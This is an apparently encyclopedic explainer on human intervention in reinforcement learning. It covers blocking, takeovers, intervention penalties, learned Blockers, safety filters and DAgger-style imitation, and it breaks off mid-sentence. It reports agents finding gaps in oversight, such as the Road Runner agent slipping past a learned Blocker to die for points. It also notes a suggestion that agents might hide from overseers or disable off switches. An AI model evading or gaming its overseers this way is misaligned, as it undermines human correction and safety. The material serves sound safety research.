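# Human intervention during reinforcement learning and whether agents learn to avoid or game it

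## What is human intervention during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Human intervention means that a person watching the agent learn steps in to change what it does. The person can reject a single action, take control for a while, or stop the attempt. In some newer systems, a trained model does part of this work.

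Human intervention during reinforcement learning resembles a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. The learner steers while the instructor watches. If the car drifts towards a parked van, the instructor presses a second brake pedal and the lesson continues. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the same comparison before testing the idea on Atari games. It also cites the safety drivers who sit in self-driving cars and take control when they expect the software to do badly.

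A driving instructor who can brake for the learner lets them practise on real roads before they are fit to drive alone. But when the instructor brakes for a van, the learner may conclude either that they were too close to it or that the instructor will deal with vans for them.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad its situation is. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines the agent's goal as maximising its return, the reward it accumulates over an episode (one attempt from start to finish).

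Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed, which matters whenever the safe way to do something is slower.

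A Q-function estimates the return an agent will get if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. In Q-learning, a common family of algorithms, each new experience moves the estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state.

Each step produces a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, written (s, a, r, s′). Many algorithms store transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Because the policy keeps changing, the buffer fills up with actions that older versions of it chose. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that off-policy algorithms can learn from such data, while on-policy algorithms assume that the current policy collected everything they train on. When a human takes control, the actions also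 come from outside the current policy, so off-policy learning seems well suited to interventions. However, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning can become unstable when the policy that gathers the data differs too much from the optimal one.

Behaviour cloning, a related technique, needs no reward. A person performs the task, and the program uses supervised learning to adjust its policy π until its actions match the person's. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, write this as minimising the sum, over all recorded steps, of ‖π(s) − a‖², the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's. They use "demonstration" for a whole episode that the human performs and "intervention" for only the part of an episode where the human thinks a correction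 is necessary. Because competent people rarely get into trouble, their demonstrations follow stable paths, and a cloned policy that drifts off those paths meets states for which it has no example. This mismatch between training data and later experience is a case of distribution shift. Algorithms such as DAgger are designed to correct it by collecting expert labels for the states that the learner itself reaches.

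### Why trial and error needs an overseer

A model-free agent has no model of its environment, so it cannot predict what an action will do. It learns that an action is bad by taking it, or a similar one, and receiving the bad result. A huge negative reward for hitting a pedestrian does not solve this problem, because the agent receives it only after a collision. Learning this way is tolerable for most mistakes, such as driving too slowly, but not for catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues define these as actions that the overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, so the agent cannot be allowed to try them even once.

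Other methods could also keep an agent from having to cause a catastrophe before it learns to avoid one, but each has a limitation. The agent could make its mistakes in a simulator, but what it learns has to transfer to the real world, and simulating how people react is infeasible for many of the tasks where safety matters most. It could start from a cloned policy, which will be much safer than a random one, but later reinforcement learning can bring the catastrophic behaviour back. An agent with a good model of the world might infer the danger from safe experience, much as chemists avoid compounds that no human has ever been exposed to, though Saunders and colleagues offer this as a hope for future work.

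They therefore call human oversight the only current means of avoiding all accidents in complex real-world domains. That is a little too strong as a general rule. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods in which a program checks every action against a mathematical model of the system and allows only those it can prove safe. These methods give hard guarantees, but they require a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the system. Where nobody can write such a model, a person has to judge which actions are safe.

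People intervene to speed up learning as well as to prevent danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and intervened when they judged its behaviour unsuccessful or its progress too slow. Much of the recent robotics work uses intervention for this reason, because timely help saves hours of fruitless exploration. The record of an intervention alone therefore does not show whether the person was preventing a disaster or merely thought the agent was taking too long.

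### What sets one scheme apart from another

According to *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots in the real world, human-in-the-loop methods differ mainly in when the human takes over and how the algorithm reuses the resulting data. Whether an agent learns to avoid danger or only to avoid interruption also depends on the form of the intervention, any penalty attached to it, and what happens to the overseer after training.

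Intervention schemes differ in who decides when to intervene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) separates human-gated schemes, in which the person takes control on their own judgement, from robot-gated schemes, in which the learning system requests help when an estimate, for example of risk, crosses a threshold. Human gating requires constant attention, which robot gating avoids, but robot gating works only as well as the estimates behind it. A third option is to leave the decision to a learned overseer. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the overseer estimates at every step how promising the current course is, converts the recent trend in that value into a trigger score, and overrides the policy with a short recovery sequence when the score crosses a threshold. The transitions from the recovery go into the replay buffer, and a human can still take over if the recovery fails. This arrangement remains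 unusual, and the follow-up paper, *UniIntervene++* (2026), notes that existing systems generally leave the monitoring, timing and correction to the operator.

A human can intervene in three ways. A block replaces one proposed action with a safe one before it takes effect. A takeover gives the human control for a time, after which the agent resumes. A stop ends the episode. The agent's speed often determines which of these is practical. In the simulated quadrotor landings of Goecks and colleagues, the agent acted about once every 95 milliseconds. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs more than 100 milliseconds to process a single observation, so nobody could vet each of the quadrotor's actions. Its supervisor instead held down a joystick trigger to take over, flew the vehicle back on course and let go. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a human could block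 individual actions.

Blocking an action also works only if the harm can still be prevented at the last moment. Braking can stop a car before it hits a van, but a car already sliding on ice needed a different decision some seconds earlier.

Some schemes add an intervention penalty, a negative reward given because the overseer stepped in. This makes the overseer's disapproval part of the reward the agent tries to maximise, whereas without a penalty the agent has to learn from what happens after the correction. Saunders and colleagues replace the step's ordinary reward with the penalty, while the version that Krasowski and colleagues describe adds the penalty to that reward.

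After an override, the agent's records could also list either of two actions as the one taken, the proposed action that the policy chose or the executed action that the environment received. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) formally distinguishes the virtual policy, which is the rule the agent has learned, from the empirical policy, which is the behaviour that results after any modification. If an overseer always replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, a virtual policy that picks the dangerous action 90% of the time produces an empirical policy that never takes it. Which of the two policies training improves depends on the learning algorithm.

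The *Q-OIL* experiment suggests that the action executed during a correction is not always the better one to learn from. Measured against a reference Q-function, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The comparison concerns single actions, so a takeover may still rescue an episode that the robot would have failed. But an algorithm that treats every human action as correct will copy many that were no better than the robot's.

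Finally, oversight may continue after training or end with it. Saunders and colleagues trained a Blocker, a classifier that imitates the human's blocking decisions, and left it in place permanently, so the agent never had to be safe on its own. Langlois and Everitt consider the opposite case, an autonomous car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but not afterwards. A policy that relies on the supervisor would then be dangerous.

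### One control step of a simulated lander

LunarLanderContinuous, a standard test problem, makes these choices concrete. The agent controls the main and side thrusters of a small spacecraft and has to land it between two flags. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) uses this task among others. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

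The lander is 10 metres up and falling at 6 metres per second. Its policy selects no thrust from the main engine. One more step without thrust would make a crash unavoidable, and a crash gives a reward of about −100. The overseer blocks the action and fires the engine at full thrust instead. The reward for this step is −1, the fuel penalty, and the lander is now in a slower, safer state with an expected further return of 60. With γ = 0.99, the target for the Q-function is −1 + 0.99 × 60, or 58.4.

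Which action gets the credit after an intervention remains an open question. Krasowski and colleagues list four possible records: the proposed action with the reward received, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action. Imitation methods, Blockers and methods that use the intervention itself as a signal record different data.

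| What the scheme keeps | Record of this step | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, engine off, −1, s′) | "Engine off" moves towards 58.4, as if it had caused the soft descent |
| Proposed action plus a penalty of 10 | (s, engine off, −11, s′) | "Engine off" moves towards 48.4 |
| Executed action | (s, full thrust, −1, s′) | "Full thrust" moves towards 58.4; "engine off" gets no data |
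| Executed action, and proposed action with penalty | Both of the two records above | Both actions get a value, 10 points apart |
| Behaviour cloning pair | (s, full thrust) | The policy copies the correction; no reward is involved |
| Label for a Blocker | (s, engine off, "blocked") | The overseer's stand-in improves, not the lander |
| Intervention as reward | A negative reward where the intervention begins | The agent learns to steer clear of interventions |
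| Intervention as preference | In s, full thrust ranks above engine off | The policy shifts towards the human's choice |

The top row is troubling because firing the engine is also worth 58.4, so the agent has no reason to brake rather than let the overseer brake. A penalty puts the two actions in the right order, but the value of 48.4 reflects the size of the penalty and is far above the −100 that an unsupervised lander would receive. Recording the executed action keeps the data accurate, but the agent then learns nothing directly about the action it proposed. Krasowski and colleagues expect recording the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and recording the executed action to suit off-policy ones.

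A takeover would extend this single step to perhaps dozens, all containing the human's actions. A stop ends the episode, and the return after that point is zero by definition. An agent that could have expected 60 more points loses them, so the stop acts as a punishment even if nobody intended one. For an agent that still performs badly early in training and has an expected return of −40 for the rest of the episode, the same stop avoids that loss and so acts as a reward.

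An intervention thus contains two kinds of feedback. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which tells the agent how well it is doing, from corrective feedback, which tells it how to improve. The overseer's decision to step in is evaluative, and the action they then take, such as firing the engine, is corrective. Most of the schemes in the table use only one of the two.

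### Two ways for training to go wrong

An agent can exploit gaps in the oversight without planning to. Random exploration will eventually find a harmful action that the overseer misses, and if that action also earns reward, ordinary reward learning will make it more frequent. For example, if the lander's overseer checks only vertical speed, a policy that comes in fast and sideways goes unpunished until it reaches the ground. Saunders and colleagues saw one of their Atari agents find such a gap in a Blocker. Langlois and Everitt add that an agent might steer towards situations where the overseer has less control over it, by hiding from view or by disabling an off switch in advance.

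The intervention rate is the share of steps or episodes in which the overseer steps in. It can fall without the agent becoming safer or better at its task. For example, a lander that hovers until time runs out gives the overseer no cause for alarm, but it fails to land. Krasowski and colleagues mention a related problem, in which an agent learns to act safely while ignoring its objective. The rate can also fall because a tired supervisor lets more through, or because a robot-gated scheme raises its threshold for requesting help while the policy stays the same. Distinguishing these cases from real learning requires counting crashes and landings as well as interventions, and including some flights with no overseer.

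## Can a learned blocker replace the human who prevents catastrophes?

Deep reinforcement learning usually takes millions of steps, too many for a person to watch. In their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person block dangerous actions for only a few hours before a learned Blocker took over. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in two of three Atari games, but in the third the agent found a way past it.

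The study dates from 2017, and its agents and image classifier are long out of date, but the two problems it ran into are still relevant. Agents forget dangers they no longer encounter, and training for reward tends to expose errors in the classifier that restrains the agent.

### The three phases of HIRL

The first phase lasted about 4.5 hours. An untrained agent began playing a slowed-down game while a human overseer watched every frame. Two of the paper's authors served as overseers. Each time the overseer blocked a catastrophic action, the agent received a penalty. The software stored every state and proposed action, and labeled whether the overseer had blocked the action.

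In the second phase, the researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), on these labels. The Blocker took a game image and a proposed action, computed a number between 0 and 1, and blocked the action if that number exceeded a threshold. Because a false negative allows a catastrophe while a false positive only restricts the agent, the researchers started with a low threshold, which blocked far too many actions, and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

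In the third phase, the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker as the only overseer. It kept blocking and penalising, but the researchers no longer updated it.

Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe. They also simplified the Blocker's task by having it decide only whether to block an action, while a fixed rule for each game supplied the safe replacement.

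| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What happened after a block | Result under HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move went ahead without the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent chose again until the Blocker let an action through | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

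All three catastrophes are "locally avoidable", meaning the agent can still prevent them by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the agent can move up one step before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is usually not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The restriction to locally avoidable catastrophes made oversight much easier, since the human only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and needed no skill at the game. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the lead author generalises from this that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

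### Results in the three games

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell by a factor of 50, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The aim was to have no deaths, but at the lower rate there would still be about 1,000 in ten million frames.

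Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, though it could have, because the same proposed action sometimes takes effect and sometimes does not. Their HIRL agents improved faster and scored higher than comparison agents that nobody blocked.

An agent that adapts quickly to being blocked can leave a learned blocker short of training data, as happened at first in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen, and after the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the Blocker had no examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

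Saunders and colleagues left Road Runner out of the extended abstract they presented at a 2018 conference, so that version includes only the two successes.

### Why a penalty without blocking did not work

To test whether blocking was necessary, the researchers trained a comparison agent whose catastrophic actions were blocked by a human only at the beginning. After that, the actions took effect and the agent received a penalty for them. The penalty was larger than the best total reward an agent could earn, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no reward gained through a catastrophe could make up for it. The comparison is weaker in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the rewards from the rest of the game.

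The comparison agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but in all three games its catastrophe rate appeared to level off above zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something else. Once an agent avoids a danger, its new experience contains no examples of it, but each update still changes the weights that the avoidance depends on. Eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again, is penalized and relearns to avoid it, and the cycle repeats.

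Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had described this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), naming it after Sisyphus, whose boulder in Greek myth always rolled back down the hill. They found that agents periodically returned to catastrophic states even in toy problems.

The Pong experiment separated two possible causes of an agent's catastrophic proposals: forgetting and random action selection. Such an agent normally picks its actions at random, according to probabilities its network assigns, so it might occasionally choose a bad action by chance. The researchers counted how often an agent trained under HIRL proposed catastrophic actions, all of which the Blocker stopped. They then switched off the randomness, the learning, or both.

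| Learning rate | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Random, by probability | 0.012 (0.004) |
| 0.0001 | Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| 0 | Random, by probability | 0.003 (0.001) |
| 0 | Always the most probable | 0 (0) |

Removing the agent's randomness alone raised the rate of catastrophic attempts from 0.012 to 0.079. Stopping its learning alone cut the rate from 0.012 to 0.003, and doing both brought it to zero. Most of the attempts therefore came from continued learning, with a minority due to chance. The researchers do not say why the agent without randomness did worse. It may have repeated its preferred action whenever that action became catastrophic, until an update corrected it.

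The table shows only that continued updates cause the attempts, and some instability in the learning algorithm other than forgetting could produce the same numbers. But forgetting fits another measurement well. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders expects the agent eventually to stop proposing blocked actions, at which point it should be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this only for an agent that no longer learns or acts at random. While still learning, the agent proposed a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes, so it needed the Blocker to keep its perfect record.

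The Blocker avoids forgetting because its weights stay fixed. Lipton and colleagues also stored information about danger in a separate network. Their "fear" model predicts the probability of an imminent catastrophe, and the learning algorithm penalizes the agent in proportion to that probability, but the model cannot stop an action as the Blocker can.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

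In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that collects points for eating birdseed while a coyote chases it. If the bird dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of that level. An agent that has not yet mastered Level 2, which takes a long time, can earn more points this way than by advancing. Other researchers had already seen agents learn this trick, known as the Score Exploit. A good Blocker should have ruled it out by preventing all deaths on Level 1.

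The first Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for the game kept deaths rare early on, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In videos, the agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The corner looks different from the rest of the screen, and the Blocker presumably had too few training examples like it.

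The death rate had also spiked a few times before then, but reward fell during those spikes, so the agent gained nothing from these failures of the Blocker. Only the later rise came from a version of the Score Exploit.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. After they retrained it, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the trouble thus came from human mistakes that were quick to fix once someone knew to look for them. It is less certain whether the second Blocker would have kept working for longer, because agents in preliminary experiments had already found different gaps in an even earlier version.

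A Blocker can become unreliable during training even if the agent has no intent to deceive it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to die and the Blocker recognises 99 of them, making it 99% reliable on this sample. HIRL penalises only blocked attempts, so training makes attempts like those 99 rarer. The missed attempt earns extra points without a penalty, so training makes attempts like it more common. If this continues, nearly all the remaining attempts will be of the kind the Blocker misses, and its reliability will be close to 0% even though its weights have not changed.

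The agent does not need to know that the Blocker exists. The researchers compare the process to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though a person may find them easy. Because of this process, a test on held-out data, which measures the Blocker's performance on past behaviour, is a poor guide to how it will perform once the agent has adapted.

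The Pong Blocker was much more robust. The researchers trained it on one agent, then used it to restrain agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm, as well as an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

Two differences from Road Runner probably account for this. First, the Pong catastrophe depends on little more than the height of the paddle, so 120 labelled examples covered it well. Second, ordinary Pong gives no reward for entering the zone. The catastrophe-seeking agent had received such rewards in earlier training, so it started with a strong tendency to enter the zone, but the game no longer rewarded it for getting past the Blocker. Road Runner is a harder test because it does reward the agent for getting past the Blocker.

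### Blockers that look ahead

Several later systems learn a model of the environment and use it to predict where the agent's current course will lead. These predictions could also help with catastrophes that are not locally avoidable.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used such a model mainly to gather better training data. Their agents had to cross two small grid worlds without stepping into fire or water. One agent learned a model of the grid from random moves and used it to plan its route, while a human blocked bad actions for up to 1,000 steps. After 1,000 steps in the water world, a Blocker trained on this agent's data classified 89% of actions correctly, compared with 78% for one trained on data from an agent without a model.

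The paper also claims that the model raised average recall, the share of dangerous actions that a Blocker catches. But in the paper's own table, recall averaged over the four amounts of training data was 98% with the model and 98.5% without it, so the gain was in fewer false alarms.

In the water world, a Blocker cut the number of catastrophes during training only from 188 to 157 for the agent without a model, even though the Blockers in this test had caught at least 96% of dangerous actions on held-out data. For the agent that started with a model, the number fell from 100 to 22. In the fire world, it fell from 162 to 54 without a model and from 49 to 7 with one. The reduction of only about a sixth in the water world, despite the high recall, suggests that the agent without a model soon met situations that the held-out data had not covered. Prakash and colleagues warn that a Blocker is hard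 to train for states the agent has never encountered.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) apply the Blocker to predicted future states as well as the current one. Before each action, their system simulates the next several steps in a learned model, and four Blockers estimate the danger at each step. If the highest average estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and chooses a safer action.

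Two versions of a simple task show why looking ahead helps. A puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, at a top speed of 0.025 units per step. In the first version, it can brake by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once and the catastrophe is locally avoidable. In the second, it can brake by only 0.002 per step and needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. HIRL worked in the first version but not in the second or in three other tasks involving a robot arm and a four-legged walker. The system that looked ahead came close to zero catastrophes in both versions of the puck task.

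The comparison does not isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the new system also used a graded penalty and a bonus for exploring safe regions. But the two methods shared the same Blocker and the same way of replacing actions, and HIRL failed where a last-moment correction comes too late. Xu and colleagues also found that an agent with no overseer kept causing catastrophes after its performance had stopped improving, a familiar sign of forgetting.

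Another of their tests shows how little an agent may learn from a Blocker that works. They removed the penalty, so an agent got no direct signal that anything was wrong when the Blocker replaced its action. About a quarter of the puck's routes led through the forbidden area. With +100 for reaching the target and −100 for a catastrophe, a policy trained without any information about the danger would average ¾ × 100 − ¼ × 100, or 50 points. The trained agents scored somewhat better than that. The researchers attribute this to the Blocker's mistakes, which let through some catastrophes that the agents learned from.

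Each task still required 3 to 5 hours of human labeling. To collect enough examples, the researchers sometimes started the agent near an obstacle and withheld the crash penalty so that it would not learn to stay away too soon. This is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify with a real robot.

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) returned to Atari with a system that simulates 512 possible futures before each action. It hands control to a separate safety policy unless about 99% of those futures avoid a violation for the next 30 steps, or two seconds of play. Violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the shooting game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in the submarine game Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell in Seaquest. These results come from single training runs, and the safety labels came from the game's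 internal state, with no human involved. Even with accurate labels and a learned model of the game, the agents committed thousands of violations.

The Road Runner problem can be addressed more directly by looking for a learned model's errors before any agent can exploit them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, did this with a reward model instead of a Blocker. Human contractors spent 160 hours exploring a 3D arena safely, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. A contractor then rated scenes generated by the simulator, and the researchers used these ratings to train a first reward model. Next, the system searched for the simulated scenes that this model scored highest and lowest, and a contractor rated those too. Any behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly would tend to show up in this search, where it could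 do no harm.

The resulting agent had to eat apples without falling off the edge of the arena. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contractors had caused all of those falls while exploring. However, it ate only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three after falling more than 900 times. The method also depends on people recognising danger, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that people may not be able to do this with more advanced systems.

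### Safety filters since 2025

Most recent work on this problem comes from robotics and uses the term "safety filter" for a component that corrects proposed actions before they take effect. A filter does the same job as a Blocker, but it usually relies on a model of the robot or a programmed measure of harm rather than examples of human blocks.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes how a filter's corrections to an agent changed as the agent trained on a simulated drifting car. At first, the filter heavily changed the agent's proposed paths, but the car still strayed so far that episodes ended early. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths, the filter made fewer corrections and the car drove for longer. Because the driving also improved, the fall in corrections probably reflects real learning.

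Constant correction need not limit how good an agent can become. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a suitable filter can reach the best performance that safety allows, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. The filter must keep the system safe whatever the agent proposes and leave alone every action that is already safe, so a learned classifier with a gap like the one in Road Runner does not qualify.

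The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may rely on it, and suggests adding the size of the corrections to the training objective so that the agent learns to propose safe actions itself. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) accepts this reliance and permanently pairs each policy with the filter it trained with. The policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections because corrections interrupt their task.

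The closest recent counterpart to the Road Runner test appears in the work of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*. Their filter relies on a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the worst harm that will follow if the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. A value of zero or less means that the action is safe. The filter is a network trained to minimise

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ · max(0, Q + δ),

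where δ is a small safety margin. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second punishes the filter for letting danger through. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

In the simplest experiment, an object moves along a line and is safe between positions −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. As in Road Runner, the agent earns more reward by violating the safety rule, so it benefits from finding any exploitable gap in the filter. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with several different filters and measured how many of the episodes that could have stayed safe from the start did so, as a share.

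| Filter in place during training | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter, trained alongside the agent | −220.6 | 100% |
| The same filter, frozen, with a new agent | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Learned filter with λ at half its normal maximum | −220.5 | 99.99% |
| Learned filter with λ at a quarter of its normal maximum | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Hand-designed filter that ignores limits on acceleration, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
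| The same hand-designed filter, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The second row is the most encouraging, because a new agent had an incentive to find a gap in a frozen filter and almost never did. But the fourth and sixth rows show that this protection can fail abruptly. Agents behind a filter that was too weak earned more reward and broke the safety rule in practically every episode. Even a moderately flawed filter can lead to many accidents, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the filter allows.

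This task has only two variables, position and velocity, so there are few places where a gap could go unnoticed. The researchers also evaluated the safest of three late versions of each agent. They then tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep clear of an area representing a person. While walking, it stayed clear in 99.95% of episodes with the filter and 80.37% without it. When something pushed it at the start, it stayed clear in 85.45% with the filter and 21.53% without it. Trials on a real robot were demonstrations without statistics, and Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal safety guarantee.

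Their filter also improves on the Atari Blocker by continuing to learn from the situations the agent gets into and storing past violations so that it does not forget them. But the agent has to commit those violations first, and a programmed formula has to score them, which is far easier to arrange in a simulator than in the real world.

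## How does an imitation learner use human takeovers?

An imitation learner learns only by copying a human, unlike the agents behind Blockers and safety filters, which learned their tasks from a reward. A takeover shows the imitation learner what to do in a situation it was handling badly. The standard method is HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which dates from 2018 and is still used as a baseline in 2026 robotics papers.

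### Why copied behaviour drifts

Once a cloned policy makes a mistake and leaves its teacher's path, it tends to make more. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) estimates the resulting loss by assuming that the learner never recovers from its first mistake. If it errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In an episode of T steps, the T − t + 1 steps from t onward are then lost. Summed over all t, the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 when mistakes are rare. With one error per 1,000 steps, the policy loses on average about 4.9 steps of a 100-step episode and 18.8 steps of a 200-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

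Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the total cost of an episode, each step costs between 0 and 1, π* is the expert's policy, and ε is the learner's error rate in the states the expert visits. For some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. When Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra laps by a human expert did not improve its driving. The laps were very similar, and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

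### DAgger and its guarantee

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its own mistakes. The first policy copies ordinary demonstrations. That policy then drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The labels are added to the earlier data, a new policy is trained on all of it, and the process repeats.

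The bound for a policy trained this way is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

plus a constant. Here ε measures errors in the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the square returns. DAgger therefore offers no such protection against mistakes that nobody can undo, which are the ones a Blocker exists to prevent.

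In Super Tux Kart, DAgger collected about 1,000 labels per round, from one lap, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy had no example of what to do when Mario was right next to an obstacle, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and its policies learned to get him free.

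Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth comes partly from the loss used to train the cloned policy. They instead use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner uses one policy for every time step, the cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on that. The result assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful when the expert is a person who sees things the learner's sensors miss.

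The case for corrections is stronger in robotics, where actions such as steering angles vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a stable system, but finds that expert data with good coverage avoids this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a better learning procedure cannot solve the problem by itself, and studies two remedies: predicting several actions at a time and collecting more varied data. However, these are worst cases. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walking robot, longer episodes did not make the cloned policy worse relative to the available reward.

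### Why labelling without control is hard for people

In DAgger, the expert names the right action at every step while the learner drives. The Mario planner could do this easily because it calculated each action from the game's state. A person steers by turning the wheel a little, feeling the car respond and adjusting. But in the simplest form of DAgger, the wheel has no effect on the car, so the person gets no response to adjust to.

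DAgger also has a mixed form, which executes the expert's action with probability β at each step and the learner's otherwise. This helped slightly in Mario, where it freed the character from places where he would otherwise have kept producing the same data. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that it suits people badly. Control can switch between the human and the learner from one step to the next, which feels like a lag in the steering, and people tend to respond to lag by overcorrecting. Pilots trying to control an unstable aircraft can cause oscillations in the same way. In a real car, mixing also means that a half-trained policy drives part of the time. Raising β gives the human more control but makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations, and at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning.

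### How HG-DAgger works

HG-DAgger gives the human uninterrupted control for as long as they want. Training starts from a cloned policy because an untrained one would spend its time in states a competent driver never encounters.

In each round, the learner drives and the expert watches. The expert has in mind a permitted set, which contains the states they consider safe. Nobody writes this set down, so it shows only in the expert's decisions. When the car leaves the permitted set, the expert takes over, steers back to a safe and stable state and returns control. The human thus acts as a gate, g(x), which is 1 when the state x lies outside the permitted set and 0 when it lies inside. The rollout policy, which determines what the car does while the researchers gather data, is

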